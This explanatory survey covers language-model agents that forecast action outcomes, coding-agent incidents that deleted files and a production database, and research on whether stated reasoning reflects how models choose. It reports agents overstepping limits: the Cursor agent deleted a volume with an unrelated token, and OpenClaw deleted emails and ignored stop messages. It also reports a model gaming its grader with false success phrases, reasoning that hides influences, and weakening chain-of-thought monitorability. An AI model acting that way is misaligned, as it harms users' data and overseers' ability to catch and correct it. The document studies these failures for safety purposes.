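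Chen and Chen explain this puzzle by saying that when the model has to choose, a prediction restates what it already knows. Late in a game, the model would otherwise have to search a long record to find out whether it had already checked shelf 4. A prediction about shelf 4 repeats what the agent saw there, so the agent is less likely to go back. With self-simulation, the share of moves that returned to an earlier place fell from 39 to 32 percent, and the average game shortened from 17.3 to 13.7 steps.

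In one game, the agent had to find a watch and put it on a safe. Without predictions, Qwen searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, searched the same shelves again and failed. With predictions, it guessed that there were watches on the armchair and the dresser. It found nothing on the armchair, tried several other likely places, then found a watch in a drawer and finished the game in 16 steps. The dresser did have a watch, but the agent never went there.

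The best evidence for this explanation comes from the note that only repeats what the agent last saw at a destination, without predicting anything. It accounts for 8 of the 12 extra games that Qwen won with self-simulation, and the other 4 may well be due to chance. The predictions also have to be about the right action. When the researchers shuffled them among the options, Qwen won only 76.1 percent of games.

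However, the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from Qwen. The reminders added only 1.5 points for Gemma, which did no better with self-simulation than when it took its first proposal. Without lookahead, Qwen's first visits found the hidden object 16 percent of the time, and its guesses about hidden objects were right twice as often. Those guesses drew on what the model already knew about where people keep things, so the predictions did more than remind the agent of what it had seen.

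### Learning from failed predictions

An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that turns its failed predictions into rules. When a result contradicts a prediction, the agent writes a hypothesis about what the action requires and changes. It can rely on the hypothesis as a rule only after evidence from separate tasks confirms it, and it narrows or drops the rule if it finds a counterexample.

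In one ALFWorld task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. It was holding the mug at a countertop across the kitchen from the fridge. When it relied on its own expectations, it predicted that the command to cool the mug would work. It got the reply "Nothing happens." and never recovered in the 50 decisions it had. With a rule it had formed when cooling bread and confirmed on lettuce, it predicted that the command would fail away from the fridge, so it went to the fridge first and finished in 10 decisions.

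These are the percentages of 134 ALFWorld tasks that agents finished when they had no record of earlier tasks beyond any learned rules:

| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no separate predictions | 33.6 | 46.3 |
| Predictions from the language model alone | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Predictions corrected by tested rules | 66.4 | 76.1 |

Untested predictions helped Haiku but not GPT-5.4, and tested rules helped both a great deal. The rules also let the agent build short plans and exclude actions, so better prediction may not explain the whole improvement. Each rule has a precondition and an effect, like a line in the delivery robot's table, and the agent needed only eight to ten rules.

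Wang and colleagues also tested Haiku's predictions on 1,500 new ALFWorld actions. Haiku correctly predicted whether an action would work 84.5 percent of the time. That is less impressive if most of the actions worked, because always predicting success would also score well. Haiku correctly predicted the complete change in the household's recorded state for 65.7 percent of actions without the learned rules and 76.1 percent with them.

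### Training a model to predict

The rules leave the language model unchanged, but developers can also train a model to predict the results of actions. Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million web interactions, and in WebDreamer it did nearly as well as GPT-4o on live websites. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used more than 10 million records of agents working in terminals, browsers, phones and other software. Its models read the history and the next action, then predict what the software will return.

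The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict such replies, then tested whether this made it a better agent. Its success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from about 33 to 40 percent, although this training did not include carrying out tasks. The share of correct predictions in its reasoning rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

In one task, the agent had to make a mail server pass messages to a mailing-list program, but the server kept rejecting the address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would check addresses after routing, so a routing rule would be enough. It tried variations on this idea until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the address first. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

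The accuracy figures cover only the turns in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction, and the trained model may have made its predictions in easier situations. Even after training, more than one prediction in five was wrong. If errors were independent, three predictions in a row would all be right only 48 percent of the time.

Large general-purpose models imitated software about as well as the specially trained ones. The Qwen Team had GPT-5.2 grade predicted replies from 0 to 100 by comparing them with the real ones. The team's largest model scored 58.7, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. The grades combine five qualities, including format and realism, so they aren't percentages of correct predictions. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five.

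Training a model to predict can also teach it to claim success. The team used another language model to grade the predictions during training, and the model being trained learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". These phrases raised its grades without making its predictions more accurate. The team countered this partly by having programs check some of the predictions.

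### Plans that succeed only in imagination

In ALFWorld, nothing happens until the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players secretly write orders that all take effect at once. A program trained on human games chose the agent's orders, and a language model predicted the next board. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases of play, it held at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as at the start.

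When OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the boards, the agent succeeded in 83.6 percent of 500 imagined games. When the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game engine, it succeeded less than half as often, in 39.8 percent of games. An agent that played in the engine from the start succeeded in 65 percent. That agent could respond to the real board in every phase, while the replayed orders were fixed, so bad predictions don't explain the whole gap between 39.8 and 65 percent.

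This optimism appeared only when GPT-6-Sol had to predict what the other players would do. When the researchers supplied the orders of all seven players, the agent succeeded in 41 percent of imagined games and 41.4 percent of replays. GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5 percent of the time when it had everyone's orders, and 7.5 percent when it had only the agent's.

Choosing between plans adds to the optimism. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and a model's forecasts are too high for some and too low for others. The plan with the best forecast will be one whose forecast is too high. Ni and colleagues saw this with a small model they had trained on 320,000 Diplomacy transitions. As they gave it more options, the predicted gain for the option it ranked highest kept rising, but the real gain did not.

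### Reading an agent's forecast

A person checking an agent's plan should therefore expect the forecast for the chosen plan to be too optimistic, even if the model's forecasts are right on average. If the same model wrote the plan and the forecast, both can contain the same error. For example, if the model hasn't learned that the delivery robot needs an empty gripper to open the lab door, its plan will ignore this and its forecast will predict that the door opens. A forecast from a different model with more knowledge is better evidence, as Llama's improvement with Qwen's predictions suggests.

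These experiments measured how useful forecasts are to language models, but people may find them more useful. The parcel-first plan omits the gripper at the step where the robot reaches the door. A forecast such as "the robot, still holding the parcel, opens the door" makes the faulty assumption explicit, so someone who knows the robot is more likely to notice it. The most important check is whether the action is possible. When Chen and Chen corrected only that part of the predictions, all three models' choices improved, by 2 to 5 points. A checker can also stop the agent as soon as a result differs from the forecast, but by then the action may already have deleted something.

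Asking for the same forecast again is an easy test, because a forecast that keeps changing can't be very reliable. Ni and colleagues repeated 17 Diplomacy prompts, and GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time for only 3 of them. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because the researchers' own trained models gave the same predictions every time for all 17 prompts and still made mistakes.

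Llama's 86 percent error rate is a poor guide to today's strongest models. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and two models three to four times its size already had error rates below 30 percent. The finding that a model's predictions add little to its choices may carry over better, since a model that knows more about an action can use that knowledge both to choose and to predict. Untested predictions did not help GPT-5.4, which fits this, although Chen and Chen warn that larger proprietary models may behave differently. They also ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. A model that reasons before it chooses may already be imagining results, as the mail-server agent did, in which case a separate prediction would add even less.

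Missing information is a problem for strong models too. In the Diplomacy experiments, GPT-6-Sol could not foresee orders that other players wrote in secret, though it is far more capable than Llama. Larger models and longer histories helped little. Similarly, an agent on an office network often can't know what a colleague is about to change.

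## Two deletions by coding agents that misjudged a command

When an agent in a simulated household tries something impossible, the program displays "Nothing happens" and the agent can try something else. On a real computer, the agent may act on its mistake in the next command. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files after trying to move them into a folder that apparently didn't exist. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on the company's test system. In both cases, the agent hadn't checked a fact that determined what its command would do.

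### The missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. According to Slashdot, he calls himself a "curious product manager" and not a developer. He asked the agent, which was working in a folder of his earlier experiments, to rename that folder and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July.

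WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's account. Readers of the forum Hacker News quoted some of the commands in a thread that the site frontpage copied. Together they give this sequence:

| Step | Assumption behind it | What seems to have been true | Check that would have shown the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the current folder | An agent can rename the folder it is in | It can't | None needed, because the agent noticed |
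| Create the new folder (`mkdir`) | The folder now exists | The command failed | Read the command's exit code, or list the parent folder |
| Move all files there (`move *`) | The files are in the new folder | The files had left the old folder, but there was no new one | List the new folder and count the files |
| Move the remaining subfolders one by one | The first move worked | It hadn't | Look for the first batch of files before moving more |

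An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes, and zero means success. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop, so he asked the agent to undo its work. The agent searched, found nothing and told him it had lost his data.

### Moving files to nowhere

Gupta's explanation of the loss depends on a quirk of the `move` command. The command moves a file into the destination if the destination is a folder, but if nothing has that name, it gives the file that name instead.

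Suppose an agent moves three files, a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, one at a time into "project", a folder it wrongly believes exists. The first move renames a.txt to "project". If the shell (the program that runs the commands) overwrites files without prompting, the second move replaces that file with b.txt and the third replaces it with c.txt. Only the contents of c.txt survive, although every command reported success. Moving a file into a folder requires the folder to exist, but `move` doesn't enforce this and renames the file if the folder is missing.

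The manual of JP Software, which makes an alternative shell for Windows, warns of exactly this result when a user misspells a folder's name. Microsoft's own shells have more protection, as Microsoft's *Move-Item* explains for PowerShell and Microsoft's page on `move` explains for the older Command Prompt:

| Moving files to a missing folder | Result |
|---|---|
| PowerShell, several files | The first file takes the folder's name, then an error stops the others |
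| Command Prompt, one file at a time | Asks before overwriting, except in a batch script |
| Command Prompt, `move *` | Stops with an error, according to a Hacker News reader |
| JP Software's shell, one file at a time | Overwrites until only the last file is left |
| JP Software's shell, several files in one command | Stops with an error |

The popular account, in which the files overwrote one another, is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and that AI had helped him write the analysis. One reader in the thread on frontpage pointed out that overwriting should have left a file with the new folder's name, but the command output showed no such file. Others suspected that Gemini CLI's restrictions on working outside its own folder had interfered with the commands. Nobody has firmly established where the files went. There is better evidence that the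 agent carried on without a destination folder, since neither Gupta nor the agent could find one.

### Looking after acting

Gupta blamed the loss on the lack of a read-after-write check, in which an agent reads back whatever a command should have changed and compares it with what it expected. Here the check would have taken one extra command. The failed `mkdir` had done no harm by itself, so the agent would have lost nothing if it had noticed the failure.

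Gemini CLI may not have been able to look for the new folder, which was the most obvious check. It told Gupta that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, where the new folder was supposed to be. It could still have checked the command's exit code, if the software passed it to the model. One Hacker News reader had seen coding tools that didn't report to the model whether a command had worked. An agent that can't see the destination could copy the files instead of moving them, and leave the originals in place until someone has checked the copies.

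Ending the destination path in a backslash would also have helped. Windows then accepts the destination only as a folder, so a move to a missing folder fails and the files stay where they are, even if the agent forgets to check that the folder exists.

The current Gemini CLI tutorial says the program shows users a proposed edit before changing a file, and it advises them to read the file again afterwards. This is sensible but leaves the check to the user. The agents in the planning experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues rarely looked at the current state themselves.

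### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment, where developers test changes before applying them to production, the live system that customers use. The agent found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on the servers of Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the production database.

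Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day before his post. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, gives the post's date as 25 April, which was a Saturday, so the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also dates the deletion to 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) mistakenly dates it to "Friday, April 25".

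These assumptions would have made each step reasonable. The agent later stated the third, but nothing shows that it held the others.

| Step | Assumption behind it | What was true | Check that would have shown the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to delete a volume | Deletion is an acceptable repair | Nobody had asked for it | Ask the user |
| Use an access token from an unrelated file | The token is meant for work like this | PocketOS had created it to manage web domains | Ask what the token is for |
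| Send Railway the command `volumeDelete` | The deletion affects only staging | The volume held production data | Look up which environments use the volume |
| Delete without making a copy | A mistake would be easy to undo | This route had no undo, and the backups vanished too | Read Railway's documentation |

The command contained the token and the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits. It didn't mention staging or production, so a person approving it would also have had to look up the ID. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained whether the two environments shared this volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

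A read-after-write check would only have confirmed that the data was gone. An agent can safely check the result of `mkdir` after running it, but it has to check what a volume contains before deleting it. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for someone watching to notice and intervene.

### Why one command could do so much

Crane blames Railway more than the agent. He writes that the company's tokens have no limits, so one created for managing domains could also delete production data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees and says customers could already create narrower tokens, including ones tied to a single project and environment. PocketOS's token had the broadest access available, and he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice of access level obvious.

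A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But most of the restrictions Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and Crane also wants to limit what it can do. For example, a token for managing the live site's domains would need access to production, but Crane doesn't want it to be able to delete the database there.

Crane also complains that Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. A developer whose comment appears on Brian Lovin's site objected that an API has nowhere to type "DELETE", so the program sending the command should ask for confirmation. A simple confirmation step might not have helped, because an agent that believed it was deleting a test volume would probably have confirmed. Crane's better suggestions are a warning that names the service using the volume, which would have given the agent the fact it lacked, and an approval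 by text message or email that an agent can't complete.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. A delay is good protection against mistakes about a command's effects because it works even if neither the agent nor anyone else understands the command when it is given.

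PocketOS contributed too. It had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and its latest usable backup stored elsewhere was three months old. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, many people on X blamed the company for trusting an agent with this work at all.

The agent did have written rules. One that it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, but the rule's purpose clearly covers it. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that limits have to be built into the systems it uses. Alexey Grigorev, a developer, reached a similar conclusion after Claude Code deleted his course platform's database. He added backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection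 against deletion, but didn't change the agent, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

### What PocketOS got back

Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. By then he had restored the three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

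Railway recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing. Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back. He explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. By Railway's account, then, Jacobs was wrong to report that PocketOS had permanently lost the records from those three months. But neither the agent nor Crane had any reason to expect a recovery.

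### Confessions after the fact

Both incidents became famous partly because of what the agents wrote afterwards. Gemini CLI told Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically" and admitted "gross incompetence". When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had violated and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this answer as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

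A model generates a confession as it does any other text, by producing a suitable reply to the conversation so far, including its earlier commands, their results and the user's angry question. That reply need not describe what led to the command, and researchers have found that even reasoning written before an answer can leave out what determined the answer. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* rightly advises caution about the details that came from the chatbot.

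The Hacker News readers disagreed about whether it is worth asking a model why it made a mistake. One said that a model asked for its reasons can only imitate a person explaining themselves. Another replied that it can still read the record of the session, often faster than the user can, and may spot where things went wrong. A third suggested testing this by giving a model an invented history of mistakes and asking why it made them. In his experience, the model will explain mistakes it never made.

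Some parts of the PocketOS confession are easy to check, because the session's log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The statement about staging is harder to check, because the agent could have written the same confession whether it believed the volume was separate from production, mixed up two IDs, or never represented the difference. The first explanation fits its actions well, since it was working on staging, but the confession adds little to that evidence.

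Gemini CLI's confession was partly guesswork. It said that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to "an unknown location". Anyone reading the log could have guessed as much, and the second statement doesn't match Gupta's later theory that the files were overwritten. The remorse is even less informative. Antigravity, another Google coding agent, expressed "infinite shame" and "total, absolute incompetence" after deleting a user's personal files, according to the user's unconfirmed July 2026 post, *CRITICAL BUG*. The similar wording suggests that the models have learned how such apologies usually sound. Antigravity's advice to turn off the computer before Windows overwrote the deleted files was more useful than its apology.

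### A lost instruction

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails for what seems to be a different reason. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told it to suggest what to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a summary, and by her account the instruction to wait got lost. The agent began deleting emails and ignored the messages she sent from her phone, so she ran to the computer to stop it. The agent probably understood what deleting an email does. A better causal model wouldn't have restored the instruction, but the software could have exempted it from compaction or blocked deletions until Yue approved them.

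### How often this happens

A single incident can refute a claim that something is impossible. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane about a deletion that had just happened, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Incidents can also reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to test, such as the missing undo, and show how much damage one command can do.

These two deletions can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody knows how many similar commands went well. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That would be about one case in 1,400 tasks if agents had carried out a million tasks in those months, or one in 1.4 million if they had carried out a billion. The category is much broader than accidental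 deletion, and a rising count may partly reflect rising use.

The reports are also a skewed sample. When an agent deletes a database and writes a confession, it makes a good story, so news outlets report it and incident databases that draw on the news include it. A developer who loses a file and restores it from git a minute later has little reason to tell anyone. Several readers of Gupta's story said that Claude had deleted their files, in one case a whole file when the user wanted to remove one function. Their accounts are good evidence that the problem isn't confined to Gemini, but people with such stories were the most likely to comment.

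The incidents also do not show that using an agent does more harm than good overall. Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that AI assistants are still "saving a lot of time". Estimating the risk would require complete logs from many sessions, including every deletion that went as intended, and a way to tell which unintended deletions the agent could have foreseen.

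## Whether an agent's stated reasoning shows how it chose

The Cursor agent explained why it had deleted PocketOS's database only after Crane asked. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, the chain of thought, often leaves out something that changed the answer, even though it looks like better evidence of how a model chose than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers have also found choices inside a network that never appear in its text. Written reasoning is still useful on long, hard tasks because models need it to do the work, though the newest models need it less than earlier ones did.

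### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard exams and added hints that pointed to one of the options. Some hints were opinions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others put the answer in the question's metadata or offered information the model wasn't supposed to have.

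The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. They counted the hint as used only if the model chose a different option without it and the hinted option with it. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the hint was the likely cause. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

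Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a few of the switches would have happened without a hint. Suppose each question has four options, and over 100 questions a model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to the other two options a total of 4 times. Random switches should be about equally common for each option, so about 2 of the 40 were random and the hint caused the other 38.

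When a model uses a hint, such as a professor's preferred answer, without mentioning it, the reader sees only an argument about the subject of the question. That argument may be sound, but it gives the reader no reason to expect that the answer would change if the professor had favoured a different option.

The percentages vary widely between tests. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, which used seven kinds of cue, DeepSeek R1 described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model that doesn't reason at length. In a test of 12 models with published weights, rates ranged from about 40 to 90 percent. Researchers who repeated the hint test could not reproduce the original figure for DeepSeek R1, and they found that models mention wrong hints more often than right ones. So 25 percent is not a general measure of how honest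 Claude's reasoning is. In all of these tests, though, models trained to reason left out some of the cues that swayed them.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The hint test can show that something is missing from the text, but not what the network did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated the network with a second one built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often stands for something a person can name, such as Texas.

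The researchers drew diagrams of which features activate which others, then tested the diagrams by changing the same features in the real model. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento.

When asked for 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

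The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But they found the same approximate and last-digit features at work in this longer exchange. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, while training gave it a different way of doing it.

Anyone can follow the explanation to confirm that the sum is 95, but it is of little use for predicting where the model will go wrong. The method inside the network should fail when the rough estimate is off by more than 5, which nobody could learn from the explanation.

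Reasoning written before an answer, like an explanation given afterward, can misdescribe how the model reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two math problems given to a model. One required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found internal features for the step they expected, the square root of 64. The other required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate. The model sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

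When the prompt suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model sometimes worked backward from it. Suppose the task is to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggests the answer is 4. Four divided by five is 0.8, so the model can write that the cosine is 0.8, multiply it by 5 and get 4. The written reasoning then looks like an ordinary calculation that happens to agree with the user.

The evidence that the model worked backward is stronger than the evidence that it skipped a calculation, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the network does and could have missed a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The examples therefore show that a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer,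 but not how often this happens.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A model can also make a choice and then write text that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

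When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model ended the next line with "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. These edits changed the final word only when made at the line break.

The edits also changed the words leading up to the line's ending. For a poem that begins with the moon's "gentle light", the model's second line without an edit was "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers activated "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", adding a meadow to fit the new ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the activated word 70 percent of the time.

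The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

When the model reached the line break, nothing it had written revealed which word it had chosen. An agent might similarly settle on a command first and then write reasons that lead to it. The poems don't show that agents do this, only that a language model can choose an ending internally and fit the text to it. The backward working on the cosine problem is closer to what a reviewer of plans should worry about, because there the text was presented as the reason for the answer.

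### What counts as a hidden plan

Researchers call this kind of choice latent planning because it happens in the model's internal state, not in its text. Some had claimed to find it whenever they could predict a model's later words from that state. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this test is too easy. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, researchers could probably predict many of the coming numbers from its internal state, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

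They count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two positions later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write text that comes before the word and makes it fit.

For example, a model may have to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The obvious word is "accountant", so the word before it should be "an", not "a". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an", the model has planned backward from "accountant". A model may also represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the model hasn't planned backward in this case.

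Hanna and Ameisen tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smallest, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. Performance on "an" rose with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80 percent of the time. A similar task asked how many dogs remained after some had left. Smaller models could work out that the answer was 1 but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they had the answer but didn't use it when choosing the verb.

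The researchers then looked for features that represented the planned word and changed them. Turning these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five made the models much better at it. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The edits had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is what the models write by default. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved, so they seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism.

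Hanna and Ameisen report that models plan when they write "an accountant" and also when they write "there is 1 dog left". The second phrase is harder to explain as a single unit, which the model could produce without planning. These plans reach only a word or two ahead. In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Forward planning seems to develop sooner than backward planning as models grow.

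### Rhymes the network holds but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found an even larger gap between what researchers can read from a model and what the model uses. They studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the model's state at the line break than from its state one word later. Being able to decode the rhyme at the line break does not prove that all three models were planning there.

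Ma and Rui tested this by replacing the network's state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line then followed the other poem's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Their rhyme changed only when the researchers replaced the state at the last word of the first line. These two models seem to draw on that word when they produce the rhyme, without using the information at the line break.

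The Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma, so size alone doesn't decide whether a model plans a rhyme at the line break. The main figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the true rate for Gemma could be from 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. Probes read the taxi's position from the network trained on shortest routes in much the same way, although editing that position rarely changed the route.

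### Agents that pass over the better action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for the value of an action, meaning the long-run reward an agent can expect from taking it. They used two simulated tasks. In Grid, an agent has to cross a map of 25 cells but can see only the cells next to it. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

In Grid, the researchers could calculate the value of each move from the distance to the goal on the part of the map the agent had seen. In WebShop, they had the agent continue 40 times from each product it could click on and compared the average rewards. They then trained a probe to identify the better action from the agent's internal state. These are the percentages of decisions:

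| Task and model | Agent chose the better action | Probe identified the better action | Probe right, agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3 | 99.7 | 37.5 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2 | 98.2 | 34.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 84.3 | 43.9 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2 | 82.3 | 39.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9 | 80.2 | 39.8 |

The agents often went back and forth between the same places. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 81 percent of its Grid attempts, although it had usually seen enough to choose a better move.

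These results do not prove that the agents knew the better move and ignored it. The researchers could also read the map from the agents' internal state, so the probe may have compared moves that the network never compared. However, the probe also did well when an obstacle made the most direct move wrong, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Pushing the network's state in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on the agent's choices. The researchers got better results with an edit learned from how the internal state naturally changes when one action becomes more valuable than another. Used with the probe, this edit raised Qwen2.5-32B's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1, which suggests the information was good enough to act on. The models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown the same gap in the strongest agents.

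If the gap occurs in agents that explain themselves, an accurate explanation could still mislead. An agent might write that the left-hand path is better, correctly reporting what its network represents, and then go right.

### Why long tasks still put reasoning into text

The hint test may make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing down any steps. In a long calculation, the model has to write some of them down. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word fragment it writes, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When a calculation relies on the text in this way, much of the reasoning has to be in it.

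The planning competition tasks fit this account, since Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its reasoning allowance on a single puzzle. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes argue that developers should use this visible reasoning for oversight, but warn that it is imperfect and fragile.

A person or program monitoring an agent needs to see only enough of its reasoning to notice trouble. If the Cursor agent had written that the volume probably belonged only to staging, a monitor would have known to check that, even if the rest of the stated reasoning was made up. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for the degree to which a monitor can catch such problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. *Monitoring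 Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

Models also seemed to have trouble hiding things in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models often failed to control what they wrote there when told to, and failed more often when the reasoning was long.

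However, the argument from long tasks applies only to the parts of a task that need many steps, and the dangerous part may need very few. An agent could need pages of text to work out why some credentials don't match, but deciding that it is acceptable to delete a volume takes little reasoning. The agent could make that decision without writing about it, much as the models in the hint test switched answers without mentioning the professor.

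### Harder problems without visible reasoning

Models can also do a growing amount of work without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

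One of the institute's tests used maths problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Time spent on maths problems isn't directly comparable to time spent planning, but many of the important decisions in an agent's plan would take a person far less than 40 minutes.

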